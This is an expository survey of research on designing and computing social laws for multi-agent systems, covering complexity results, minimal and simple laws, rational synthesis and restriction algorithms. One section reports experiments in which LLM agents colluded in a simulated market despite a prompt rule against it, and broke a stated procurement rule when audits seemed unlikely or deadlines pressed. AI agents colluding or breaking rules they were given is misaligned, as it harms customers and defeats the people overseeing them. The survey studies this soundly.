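An agent's attitude to a law also depends on the kind of goal it has. Bans remove possible futures and add none, so a law that everyone obeys can only help an agent that wants something to be true whatever happens, and can only hurt an agent that only wants something to remain possible.

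A computer can quickly check whether a given law is a Nash implementation. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even with two agents, so no known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether some law would make every agent better off is also NP-complete, even with one agent. Checking that no other law would be better for everyone is co-NP-complete, which is believed to be equally hard. If agents can state their goals in a richer logical language, all three problems appear to become PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is harder still.

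### Stating a rule and enforcing it

Agents built on large language models take their instructions from a prompt written in ordinary language, so a designer can write a law into the prompt and hope that the agent obeys. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with monitoring and fines in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the total quantity determines the price.

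Two firms can each make up to 100 units a round, split between products A and B. One firm makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs. Each product's price is 100 minus half the number of units the two firms make of it. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, it earns 1,800, and customers pay 70 a unit instead of about 63. But either firm could cheat on this division of the market and raise its profit to 2,000 by adding 20 units of the other product.

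In the first of the experiment's three conditions, the firms had no rule. In the second, their prompts prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned of possible monitoring. In the third, a program checked their quantities every round and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and in some cases suspensions. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against itself and the other two, making six pairings, and each pairing had 15 runs per condition.

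Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much more specialised the firms were, and how much more concentrated output was, than in the Nash equilibrium.

| 90 runs per condition | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

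Monitoring and fines lowered the average collusion score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rule, and by 1.21 compared with the rule alone in the prompt. The score fell in all six pairings. The rule alone made little difference overall, and it made two copies of GPT-5 Mini collude more, scoring 3.60 instead of 2.93.

Dividing the market earns each firm about 356 more per round than the Nash equilibrium. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so the fines would outweigh the gain if the program fined a firm in more than about 56% of rounds. But the threat alone did not deter the firms, whereas it does deter agents in Brafman and Tennenholtz's model. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, acting in 81 of the 90 runs.

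The experiment doesn't show that the fines caused the whole improvement, because under monitoring each firm also received a notice every round with its current status and advice to diversify across products. A fourth condition with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The score also measures the kind of behaviour the program penalised, so it could improve even if the firms found another way to keep prices high.

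The firms' profits also make it doubtful that they were colluding. In the Nash equilibrium, the two firms together would earn about 2,889 a round. Without a rule, they averaged 79,829 per run, less than they would earn in 28 rounds at equilibrium. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the experiment this one replicates, the firms divided the market but earned less than competing firms would have.

Results from other experiments are mixed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a simple instruction not to collude did lower prices in a game where firms choose prices instead of quantities. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes another pricing game, in which a language model acted as a warden and imposed fines that had little effect on collusion. They were generally a few percent of profits, far below the 35% that the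 Cournot firms faced.

Whether a fine grows with the offence may also matter. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel settles on, while fixed fines alone do not change it.

### Can a designer assume that agents obey?

A stated rule worked much better in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which asked twelve language models, acting as a company's purchasing assistant, to choose a supplier. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800. When the prompt said that the state required certified suppliers, ten of the models complied in every trial that counted (up to 25 per model).

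Mentioning a weak penalty made some models less obedient. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. Because the fine only equalled the saving from breaking the rule and an audit was unlikely, an agent that minimises expected cost should break it. Five models still complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect to a study in which parents collected their children late from daycare more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. The experiment described fines but never imposed any, so it does not show how the models would respond to paying one.

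Compliance also depended on the wording and the situation. In one version, the models were told only that a regulation existed and that there was a small fine, and the employee asking for the purchase cited an urgent deadline. No model complied in more than 9% of those trials.

The experiments' results may have differed partly because the purchasing rule named an action that the agent controlled, while the Cournot rule prohibited dividing the market, which depends on both firms. Each Cournot firm also had instructions to maximise its profit. A designer who relies on a written rule should therefore test it with the model, wording and pressures he expects. He need not test a limit that the software enforces, such as the Cournot firms' limit of 100 units a round.

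Results from simulated markets may not carry over to real ones. The Cournot market had only two firms, which could not communicate, sign contracts or leave, and the monitor saw every quantity they produced. The experiment shows that a written prohibition can fail, but it is much weaker evidence that fines of the same size would stop collusion among real firms.

It is also hard to tell why simulated firms keep prices high. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied running markets, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's response with the rival's behavior in the original. They trained a small language model against a rival that played tit-for-tat, and it learned to keep its price at the monopoly level but never to punish a price cut. When they trained it against a rival that undercut it, it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of either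 version could earn the same cartel profits, but only the second version could enforce the cartel, and it did so in four of nine training runs. A regulator who saw only the prices could not tell whether to break up an enforced cartel or correct a habit of charging high prices.

Tran and Yu also multiplied all the prices in their market by ten, which should not change how a rational firm behaves. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average price set by the model Qwen3-8B fell from 1.86 to 0.98. A designer who had tested a fine at the original prices would have to test it again at the new ones.

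## When can a suitable law be computed?

The doorway game has only nine laws, so a designer can try them all. A game with ten agents and five actions each has (2<sup>5</sup> − 1)<sup>10</sup> laws, or about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup>, and a computer that tried a million a second would need 26 years.

If the designer only wants to make a good outcome an equilibrium, he can go through the 9,765,625 outcomes instead of the laws and check, for each one, whether he is allowed to ban every profitable deviation. This takes about 391 million comparisons, or under seven minutes at a million comparisons a second. If he must also rule out bad equilibria, he still has to compare laws.

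The search is fast relative to the size of the payoff table, taking four comparisons per payoff, but the table grows exponentially with the number of agents. For twenty agents with five actions each, it would have about 95 trillion cells. A designer of a larger system has to describe it more compactly, for example by the states an agent can be in and the actions that lead from one state to another.

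Many problems of finding a law are NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem.

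### Plans that work whatever the others do

Shoham and Tennenholtz posed a basic version of the problem in their 1995 paper. An agent can be in any of n states, and some are focal states, where its journeys start and end. The result of an action depends on the law in force. For example, a car that turns left at a junction might crash, but under suitable traffic rules it is sure to complete the turn. The designer has to find a law under which every agent has a permitted plan for getting from each focal state to every other, whatever the other agents do. All the agents have the same possible states and actions and obey the same law.

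Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that this problem is NP-complete by showing that a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. In 3-SAT, one is given a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z" and must make each variable true or false so that every clause holds.

The construction can be pictured as a warehouse with narrow aisles. A robot can safely drive north along an aisle only if the law forbids driving south along it. Each aisle stands for a variable, which is true if the aisle runs north and false if it runs south. Each clause is one stage of a route, which the robot can complete by any of three aisles that runs the right way. For "x or y or not z", either x or y must run north, or z must run south. Two stages may need the same aisle to run in opposite directions, so choosing a direction that opens one stage can block the other. A law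 that lets the robot finish the route exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. With 30 aisles, there are about a billion ways to choose the directions.

The problem stays NP-complete even if the number of transitions from each state is at most a constant multiple of log n, because only a few actions lead out of each state in this construction. It can be solved in polynomial time if three more conditions hold, but dropping any one of them makes it NP-complete again.

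| Condition | What it removes from the search | Why the problem is hard without it |
|---|---|---|
| The number of focal states is constant | The designer has to fit together only a fixed number of journeys | Many short journeys can together pass through every clause |
| Plans are deterministic, so the agent always visits the same states | Each journey is a single path, with no other possibilities to prepare for | An action with an uncertain result can send the agent down any of many branches, so its plan must cover every clause |
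| Plans are short, with at most about log n / log log n steps | The number of possible paths stays polynomial | One long path can pass through every clause |

Suppose there are n = 1,024 states and 10 transitions from each. With logarithms to base 2, log n is 10 and log n / log log n is about 3, so there are at most 1,000 paths of that length from any focal state. Some steps work only if the law forbids certain actions, so each path comes with a list of bans. The designer chooses a path for each journey and checks that the bans leave every chosen path open. Two focal states require two journeys, out and back, which gives up to a million combinations to check. Three require six journeys, which gives up to 10<sup>18</sup> combinations, so this method can be impractical even though the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

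Shoham and Tennenholtz also consider systems in which a robot's state consists of separate parts, such as its location, its orientation and the position of its arm. The problem is polynomial if there are only about log n parts, each part has a constant number of possible states, and only a constant number of laws affect how each part changes. For example, a traffic law may affect where a robot goes, but a law about shutting windows does not.

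Even when the problem is hard, the designer has to solve it only once, before the agents start, and so can spend much longer computing than an agent that has to plan every journey.

### Laws that maximin agents will keep

Finding a stable law, one that maximin agents keep without enforcement, is NP-complete even if the designer has the whole payoff table. Tennenholtz proves this for two agents, again using 3-SAT. A clause's three variables can take eight combinations of truth values, and seven of these make the clause true. For every clause, he gives both agents one action for each of these seven combinations, plus an extra action that can be called a challenge. The designer wants to guarantee each agent at least 0, and the payoffs are as follows:

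- If the agents choose combinations that agree on every variable they share, both get 0. Otherwise both lose.
- A challenge wins against any combination for another clause and loses to any combination for its own clause.
- If both agents choose challenges, both lose.

A stable law cannot permit a challenge, because the guarantee of 0 would fail. It must permit a combination for every clause, or an agent could challenge a clause that has none and be sure to win. The permitted combinations must agree, because otherwise an agent that obeyed the law could lose. Together they therefore assign truth values to the variables that make every clause true. If there are several clauses, the designer cannot replace these combinations with a convention, because each permitted action deters the challenge to only one clause.

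With 20 clauses, each agent has 160 actions. A designer looking for a stable convention has only 25,600 outcomes to test, but there are about 2 × 10<sup>96</sup> possible laws.

The problem can be solved in polynomial time when one agent has n actions and the other has at most a constant multiple of log n. Suppose agent 1 has 10 actions and agent 2 has 1,024. The law can leave agent 1 any of 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 nonempty sets of actions. For each set, Tennenholtz's procedure finds the highest payoff that an action guarantees agent 2. If that payoff is high enough, the procedure permits agent 2 only the actions that guarantee it and checks whether the resulting law is stable.

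This procedure can miss a stable law when several of agent 2's actions tie. Suppose two actions are equally good for agent 2, but one would bring agent 1 less than the designer's minimum. A law that permits both fails the test, although a law that permits only the other might pass. The designer can correct this by also trying each payoff v in the table as agent 1's guarantee, and forbidding any tied action that could bring agent 1 less than v. The number of cases is still polynomial, so Tennenholtz's result holds.

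### Laws written in logic

Besides safe journeys or a minimum payoff, a designer may want to guarantee that groups of agents are able to do certain things. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express such goals. For example, a goal might require that two robots can always reach the exit together, whatever the others do. Dell'Anna and colleagues cite a 2007 result by van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge that finding a law for an arbitrary ATL goal is NP-complete. If the goal refers only to facts about a state, and not to what agents can bring about, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

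Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, use the same logic for both the laws and the goals. The designer starts with a concurrent game model, which lists the possible states, the actions each agent can take in each state, and the state that each combination of actions leads to. A law can forbid a robot to enter an aisle unless it will be able to get out again whatever the other robots do. The conditions in Shoham and Tennenholtz's laws could refer only to present facts, such as whether the aisle is empty.

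Finding a law is still NP-complete despite the richer language. To show this, Galimullin and Kuijer had to rule out that some goals require laws too long to check quickly. They prove that if any formula can tell two states apart, a formula of polynomial size can too, so the designer never needs longer conditions. The designer can also look for several laws at once, such as one that makes deliveries possible by day and another that makes cleaning possible at night.

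If a law would forbid an agent every action in some state, Galimullin and Kuijer treat the law as not applying to that agent in that state, whereas Moses and Tennenholtz reject the whole law. The agents obey the law wherever it applies and choose their actions based only on the current state. Galimullin and Kuijer expect the problem to be far harder for the richer languages that suit agents with memory.

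### Searching with a planner

*Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) uses existing planning software. STRIPS is a planning language that describes each action by which facts it requires, which it makes true and which it makes false. The designer is given the agents' actions, their starting situation and a goal for each agent. Each agent plans on its own, and the agents then act one at a time in an unpredictable order.

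The designer looks for a robust law, which is a set of forbidden actions that leaves every agent able to reach its goal and prevents the agents' plans from conflicting, in whatever order the plans are carried out. The agents pursue their own goals but obey the law, so the designer only has to consider accidental interference, not deliberate violations.

To test a law, a planner first checks that each agent can reach its goal alone. It then looks for a set of individual plans, and an order of carrying them out, that leads to a conflict. If it finds one, the law is not robust. Any robust law that adds to the current bans must forbid at least one of the actions in those plans, or the same conflict could still occur. If there are 800 actions and the plans contain 30 of them, the designer has at most 30 bans to try next instead of 800. If a law stops some agent from reaching its goal, the designer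 can also discard every stricter law, because more bans cannot help that agent.

Given enough time, this search finds a robust law if one exists, a guarantee that the evolutionary method of Morales and colleagues lacks. But with 800 actions there are 2<sup>800</sup> possible laws, and testing each one requires solving planning problems that can be hard. Nir and colleagues tried eight versions of the search on 91 problems, most of them adapted from a planning competition, and stopped each search from examining new laws after 30 minutes. Together, the versions found a robust law for 18 problems and proved that none existed for another four.

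The most successful version solved 18 of these 22 problems. It kept count of the actions that had appeared in conflicts and used the counts to decide which bans to try. Breadth-first search, which tries laws with fewer bans first, solved at most 11 but found shorter laws. For one problem about air travel, it found a law with 4 bans in 17 minutes, while depth-first search, which keeps adding bans until it reaches a dead end, found a law with 45 bans in 9 minutes.

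The same approach can handle more realistic systems if a computer can test laws for them. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) lists extensions of the test to systems with numerical quantities and to robots that move in continuous time.

### Finding a norm in records of behaviour

Logic and planning both require a model of what the agents can do. When other firms write the agents' programs, the designer may have only records of how the agents behaved. Dell'Anna and colleagues start from such records, each labelled good or bad according to whether the system met its objective. The designer has to find a norm, with the same three parts as the speeding rule, that every bad record violates and no good record does.

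Finding a prohibition or an obligation that fits the records is NP-complete. Each part of the norm corresponds to a set of states, so if the records contain 20 different states, there are 2<sup>60</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, possible prohibitions. If people already accept a norm that doesn't quite work, the designer may want to change it as little as possible, but finding a suitable revision within a given number of changes is also NP-complete.

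Requiring a perfect fit is a serious limitation. If one car in the records drove too fast without crashing, the requirement rules out a ban on that speed, even if the ban would prevent most collisions. Dell'Anna and colleagues plan to study norms that fit only most of the records.

Methods that search for a norm using records of past behavior rely on the designer to enforce it with sanctions, rather than assuming that agents will obey. The search does not predict how agents will respond to the norm, and the records show only how they behaved before it existed. For example, drivers who can no longer speed on one road may take another, where the records contain no collisions because few cars used it.

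### Designing for agents that choose for themselves

According to *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, relaxing the assumption that agents obey social laws is an urgent problem. Research on rational synthesis assumes that agents are strategic rather than obedient. In *Rational Synthesis*, Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009) consider a designer who builds a system, such as a server, that has to work with agents he does not control, such as its clients.

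The designer is given an objective for the system and one for each agent, and writes them in linear temporal logic, which can express requirements about a whole sequence of events, such as that a download must happen again and again. The designer then computes a strategy for the system and suggests one to each agent. The system must meet its objective if everyone follows these strategies, and the agents' strategies must form an equilibrium once the system is in place.

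Fisman and colleagues give the example of two programs that share files. Each program's goal is to download again and again, which it can do only when the other uploads, but uploading is not part of either program's goal. The designer writes one of the programs and makes it play tit-for-tat, starting with an upload. The other program can then keep downloading only if it keeps uploading. The designer has restricted only his own program, much as the law at the doorway got A to slow down by requiring B to copy A's move.

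Finding such strategies is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time required can grow like 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup>, which rises from about 4 billion to about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> when n goes from 5 to 6. Mathematicians have proved that no method can avoid double-exponential growth for 2EXPTIME-complete problems, whereas nobody has proved that NP-complete problems require exponential time. The same result holds for Nash equilibria, subgame-perfect equilibria and dominant strategies, which serve an agent best whatever the others do. According to *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017), this kind of rational synthesis is no harder than the classical problem of designing a system for a single environment.

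The agents may still settle on an equilibrium other than the one the designer suggests. The non-cooperative version of the problem therefore requires the system to meet its objective in every equilibrium, as does a designer who judges a law by its worst equilibrium. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* gives exact results on how hard this is for several kinds of objective when agents act at the same time. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) extends the analysis to subgame-perfect equilibria, which earlier results of this kind did not cover. It also describes the simpler task of checking whether a strategy the designer already has for the system works in every equilibrium.

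## How little does the designer need to forbid?

Among laws that achieve the same goal, a designer may prefer one that leaves the agents more freedom. A law is useful here if each agent can reach its goals while the others obey, and if certain accidents, such as collisions, never happen. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a useful law minimal if removing one or more of its bans would always make it no longer useful. A minimal law gives agents more room to adapt and may be easier to enforce, since it restricts them less.

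Their robotics example is a circular assembly line. At each step, a robot moves one station forward (clockwise), moves one back, or stays put. Two robots collide if they are at the same station. The law must prevent collisions while letting each robot reach every station. A one-way law that makes every robot move forward at every step does both, but on a ring of ten stations, a robot then needs nine steps to reach the station just behind it.

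If each robot can see whether the two stations on either side of it are occupied, the designer can replace the one-way law with two bans:

- A robot may not stay where it is if another robot is directly behind it.
- A robot may not move back unless both of the stations behind it are free.

Moving forward is always legal and safe, because a robot directly ahead has to move on and a robot two stations ahead may not move back. When no robot is close behind, a robot can now also wait or move back. The law is minimal, because relaxing either ban in any situation would let a robot stay at, or move to, a station that another robot may occupy at the next step. Its mirror image, in which moving back is always legal, is also minimal, so the designer needs another reason to choose between them.

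### Keeping existing programs working

A designer who relaxes a law already in force also has to consider the programs agents already use. On the ring, a robot programmed for the one-way law needs no changes under the new law, because always moving forward still works. Other relaxations can make existing programs fail. Suppose two agents each choose a or b, and both reach their goals unless agent 1 chooses b and agent 2 chooses a. While the law forbids agent 1 to choose b, agent 2 can safely choose either action.

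If the designer lifts the ban on b, agent 1 can still succeed with a, and agent 2 can succeed with b, so the ban was not minimal. But if agent 2 is programmed to choose a, it may now fail. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a law minimally preserving if the designer cannot relax it without causing some strategy that already works to fail. Every minimal law has this property, but so do some laws that are not minimal, such as the ban on b.

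Deciding whether a useful law remains useful after the designer lifts a single ban is NP-hard. This makes it hard to reach a minimal law by starting from a useful one and lifting bans one at a time. The newly allowed action may leave another agent unsure which of several situations it faces. That agent then needs a plan that lets it find out by trial and still reach the goal.

The problem becomes easy if each agent's goal is to carry out a plan the designer already knows. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's algorithm starts without bans and tracks every state that agent 1 could reach while agent 2 follows its plan. Whenever an action by agent 1 would push agent 2 off its plan, the algorithm bans that action in that state. It then repeats this with the roles reversed. The resulting law is minimal, and the algorithm finds it in polynomial time.

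### Laws that are simple to follow

The less restrictive law on the ring works only if robots can see behind them. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore also consider how simple a law is. They group all the situations in which the law permits an agent the same actions. Merging groups gives a simpler law. They call a useful law simple if no other useful law is simpler.

The one-way law has one group, because a robot does the same thing everywhere. The law with two bans has three groups. In the first, a robot may only move forward; in the second, it may move forward or stay; in the third, it may do anything. A robot with a broken rear sensor could follow the one-way law but not the law with two bans. Similarly, on a dark country road where drivers cannot tell whether the opposite lane is clear, a ban on all overtaking may be better than a rule that depends on oncoming traffic.

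No law on the ring is both minimal and simple. The designer can simplify any law with several groups to the one-way law. A useful law with one group must prescribe a single action everywhere, so the designer can always relax it by giving robots more choice when no other robot is near.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that a law can be both on an n by n grid where robots know only their own position. Robots start at different points on the border and travel right along the bottom row. From the bottom right corner, they move up or left at each step until they reach the top left corner. They then go down the left column, which they may enter only at the top.

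Each lap takes 4(n − 1) steps whichever route a robot chooses, so robots that start at different points of the lap never meet. On a 10 by 10 grid, up to 36 robots can share laps of 36 steps. The circuit that passed through every point took 100 steps and gave the robots no choice of route.

It is NP-hard to decide whether any useful law permits an agent the same actions in every situation, even for two agents with one goal each. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give a polynomial-time method for systems where one agent can ruin another's action but not otherwise change its result. The method also requires that the number of actions available in every state be at most about the logarithm of the number of states.

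### The fewest bans

Minimal laws can differ greatly in how many actions they forbid. Suppose a crane can swing or rest, and a robot can wait or enter one of three aisles, which are dangerous while the crane swings. The designer can prevent accidents by banning the crane from swinging. Banning the robot from all three aisles also works, and that law is minimal too, because lifting any one of its three bans would allow an accident.

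Shi and Naumov look for laws with the fewest bans in one-shot games, using a list of bad outcomes instead of the agents' payoffs. In their example, three factories, a, b and c, must each dump waste into a river on one day of every three-day cycle. The fish die if all three choose the same day. Giving each factory its own day takes six bans, but three are enough: a may not dump on day 1, b on day 2, or c on day 3. Each factory can then choose between two days.

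A law prevents a bad outcome by banning at least one of the actions that make up that outcome. Shi and Naumov represent each action as a point and each bad outcome as an edge joining its actions. The result is a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join more than two points. The designer must find the smallest set of points that touches every edge, which is the vertex cover problem. This problem is NP-hard, but known approximation methods can quickly find laws that ban few actions.

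A standard method picks a bad outcome that is still possible, bans every action in it, and repeats. The outcomes it picks have no actions in common, so any useful law needs at least one ban for each. With n agents, the method therefore uses at most n times as many bans as necessary.

In the river example, it does as badly as this limit allows, banning all nine actions instead of three and leaving the factories no day to dump. The designer can then lift bans one at a time, checking the list each time to confirm that every bad outcome remains impossible. He must also check that each factory has a legal day, because Shi and Naumov's definition of a useful law doesn't require one.

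If the factories can negotiate, a single ban may be enough. Shi and Naumov call a law gap-free if somebody is responsible whenever a bad outcome occurs, either for breaking the law or for not taking a legal action that was certain to prevent it. Suppose the law only forbids factory a from dumping on day 1. Factories b and c can then each save the fish by dumping on day 1. If the fish die on day 1, factory a broke the law, and if they die on another day, b and c are responsible. Without the law, no factory could be sure of saving the fish by itself. Finding the fewest bans for a gap-free law is also NP-hard, and the same approximation methods apply.

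The law with three bans saves the fish whatever the factories want, provided they obey it. Under the single ban, all three factories could legally dump on day 3 if that suited their production. Shi and Naumov do not model incentives, so a designer dealing with self-interested factories would need to penalize them for being responsible.

### Using the agents' own preferences

A designer who knows what agents will choose can sometimes forbid less, because he can allow harmful combinations of choices that they would never make. *Holding a Group Together* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2021) studies a group whose members each choose a position on a line, such as a political stance. Each member has a favourite position and cares only about its own choice, but the group survives only if the choices are compatible.

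Richter and Rubinstein look for a set of permitted positions, the same for everyone, such that the members' choices fit together when each picks its favourite from the set, and no larger set would achieve this. They require the set to be an interval, partly because a rule with an upper and a lower limit is easy to understand. In their account, the set adjusts without a designer, much as prices adjust in a market. It tightens when choices clash and loosens when its limits are unnecessarily strict. A designer who knew the members' preferences could also impose it.

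Suppose five robots share a lane and prefer speeds of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 km/h. To keep traffic flowing, each robot's speed must be within 1 km/h of the median, the middle of the five speeds.

| Permitted speeds | Speeds the robots choose | Median | Largest gap from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 to 6 | 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | 3.5, 4, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
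| 8 or more | 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 4.5 to 5.5 | 4.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Speeds from 4 to 6 meet Richter and Rubinstein's conditions. If the designer lowered the minimum to 3.9, for example, the slowest robot would choose 3.9 and be too far from the median. The ranges "3.5 to 4.5" and "8 or more" also meet the conditions, since neither can grow without causing a clash.

Only the range from 4 to 6 is efficient, though. Under the range from 3.5 to 4.5, the two fastest robots could go at 5.5 without disturbing anyone. But if the law let everyone go that fast, the middle robot would choose 5, and the slowest, at 3.5, would be too far from the new median.

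A minimal law in Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's sense must work whichever permitted speeds the robots choose. If it allowed two speeds more than 1 km/h apart, three robots could choose one speed and two the other. The most permissive law that applies to everyone therefore allows a range of 1 km/h, such as 4.5 to 5.5. A designer who knows the robots' preferences can double this range.

The wider range is riskier if preferences change. Suppose the middle robot's preferred speed changes from 5 to 6. If the robots may choose any speed from 4 to 6, they choose 4, 4, 6, 6 and 6, so two of them are 2 km/h from the median. The range from 4.5 to 5.5 still works.

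A permitted set also makes it easier for agents to coordinate. Richter and Rubinstein compare it with a game in which members care first about keeping the group together and then about their own positions. Suppose at least three of the five robots must choose the same speed. If three drove at 20 km/h and the others at their favourite speeds, that would be a Nash equilibrium, because there would no longer be a majority if any of the three changed speed.

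If the law permits only speeds of 5 or more, the robots choose 5, 5, 5, 7 and 9 without needing to know what the others will do. But if four robots have to agree, one of the largest permitted sets contains only the speed 6, which makes the law a convention.

### Binding only some of the agents

The designer can also restrict only some of the agents. *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games* (Rahn and Schäfer, 2015) studies players connected in a network, such as friends choosing a phone provider. For each connection, the two neighbours receive equal payoffs, which depend on both their choices and are never negative. A player may also get an extra payoff for choosing an option it likes.

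Such players can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Suppose five robots each choose between a private radio channel and a common one, and each gets a payoff of 1 for every other robot on its channel. If all use their private channels, they get nothing, and no robot gains by switching alone. If the designer requires one robot to use the common channel, each of the others gains by joining it. All five then use the common channel and get 4 each.

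Rahn and Schäfer prove a general guarantee for a designer who wants an outcome s in a game with n players. If he binds the k players who get the most in s to their actions in s, then in every equilibrium among the remaining players, the total payoff is at least k/n of the total in s.

To see why, consider what a free player would get by switching to its action in s. It would receive at least its payoff in s from its bound neighbours, because they are already playing their parts and no payoff is negative. In equilibrium, it must therefore be getting at least this much. Since neighbours get the same payoff from each other, what a bound player's neighbours receive from it in s adds up to what it receives from them. Adding up these amounts for all players shows that the total is at least the sum of the bound players' payoffs in s. They are the k highest of the n payoffs, so they make up at least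 k/n of the total. (Any extra payoff for a player's own choice fits into the same sum.)

The guarantee can't be improved in general. Suppose the five robots all have the same two channels, A and B, and the designer binds two of them to A. If the other three use B, each gets 2 from the others on B and would also get 2 by switching to A, so none of them gains by moving. The total is then 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8, exactly two fifths of the 20 they would get if all five used A.

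Binding two robots can make the outcome worse in this game. If the designer binds nobody and each robot settles on one channel, every equilibrium has all five on the same channel, with a total of 20. Binding three robots is also safe, because the other two then gain by joining them. A designer should therefore compare the guarantee with what the players would do if left alone.

Finding the fewest players to bind for a given total payoff is NP-hard. Rahn and Schäfer show that it can require solving a vertex cover problem, as finding the fewest bans can. In their construction, each link in a network has a player in the middle who benefits only if a player at one end or the other cooperates. To make sure that all the middle players benefit, the designer has to bind a player on at least one end of every link.

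Rahn and Schäfer suggest that the designer could release the bound players later, because the total would then only rise. This is true if players care only about matching their neighbours' choices. For example, the two robots bound to A would move to B once released, raising the total from 8 to 20.

It can fail if players also have preferences of their own, as a game in Rahn and Schäfer's appendix shows. If the designer binds the first of two players to coordinate, the second coordinates too, and each gets 4. If the designer then releases the first player, that player can get 5 by acting selfishly. The second player then does better by acting selfishly too, and they end up with 3 each.

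### Algorithms that search for restrictions

When agents choose from a continuous range, such as how much to produce, the designer cannot list every action to consider banning. SOAR, Oesterle and Sharon's algorithm for such games, looks for the ban, applied to all agents, that makes the total payoff in the worst equilibrium as high as possible. It starts without bans and finds the equilibrium with the lowest total payoff. This equilibrium survives any ban that leaves all its actions legal, so a ban can improve the worst case only if it removes at least one of them.

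SOAR therefore tries removing a small interval around each of these actions. It finds the worst equilibrium of each new game and repeats this until nothing is left to remove. SOAR finds an optimal restriction if every restricted game has an equilibrium, the algorithm can find the worst one, and the intervals are small enough.

One test was a Cournot game with two firms. The price is 120 minus their total output, and each unit costs 12 to make. In equilibrium, each firm makes 36 units and earns 1,296. If neither firm may make more than 27 units, each earns 1,458, or 12.5% more.

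The designer can leave amounts above 54 legal, because if the other firm makes 27 units, a firm gains only by making between 27 and 54. Oesterle and Sharon's theoretical solution bans only these profitable deviations, which are a quarter of the range from 0 to 108. In tests with markets of different sizes, SOAR banned about a quarter of the range and raised the firms' total profit by about 12.5%.

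If one firm makes 27 units, the other earns 1,458 by making either 27 or 54. So if the ban leaves both amounts legal, one firm making 54 and the other 27 is also an equilibrium. Their total profit is then 2,187, less than the 2,592 they earn without a ban. Extending the ban to just below 55 removes this equilibrium.

The gain in "welfare" also counts only the firms' profits. The restriction raises the price from 48 to 66, as a cartel would want, and the firms gain 324. Customers lose 1,134 by the usual measure, which is the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay, so a designer who cared about them would not choose this law.

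The other test was a continuous version of Braess's paradox, in which two players divide their traffic between routes. Restrictions raised their total payoff from 32 to at most 34, and reaching 34 required banning almost the whole range of choices. SOAR handles only one-dimensional choices and requires the players' payoffs as input.

*RAISE the Bar* (Oesterle, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared road closures with tolls in simulated traffic. On a random network with 59 junctions, closing one road and charging tolls each shortened the average journey by about 3%. With tolls, drivers who cared more about money had longer journeys, but with the closure, journey times did not depend on how much drivers cared about money. The researchers chose this network because closing a road helps there, so the experiment does not show how often closures help.

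On networks built from Braess's original example, closing roads reduced journey times by a few percentage points more than tolls did. The difference was much larger when Oesterle and colleagues counted tolls as a cost to drivers, but that comparison leaves out the benefit to whoever receives the money.

Oesterle and colleagues also describe a game in which they claim no common ban can help. Two players each choose a, b or c, and each gets 4 if both choose c. They treat this outcome as the only equilibrium. With the printed payoffs, however, both choosing a is also an equilibrium, because each player gets 1 and would get 0 by switching. Banning a removes that equilibrium and raises the lowest equilibrium total from 2 to 8.

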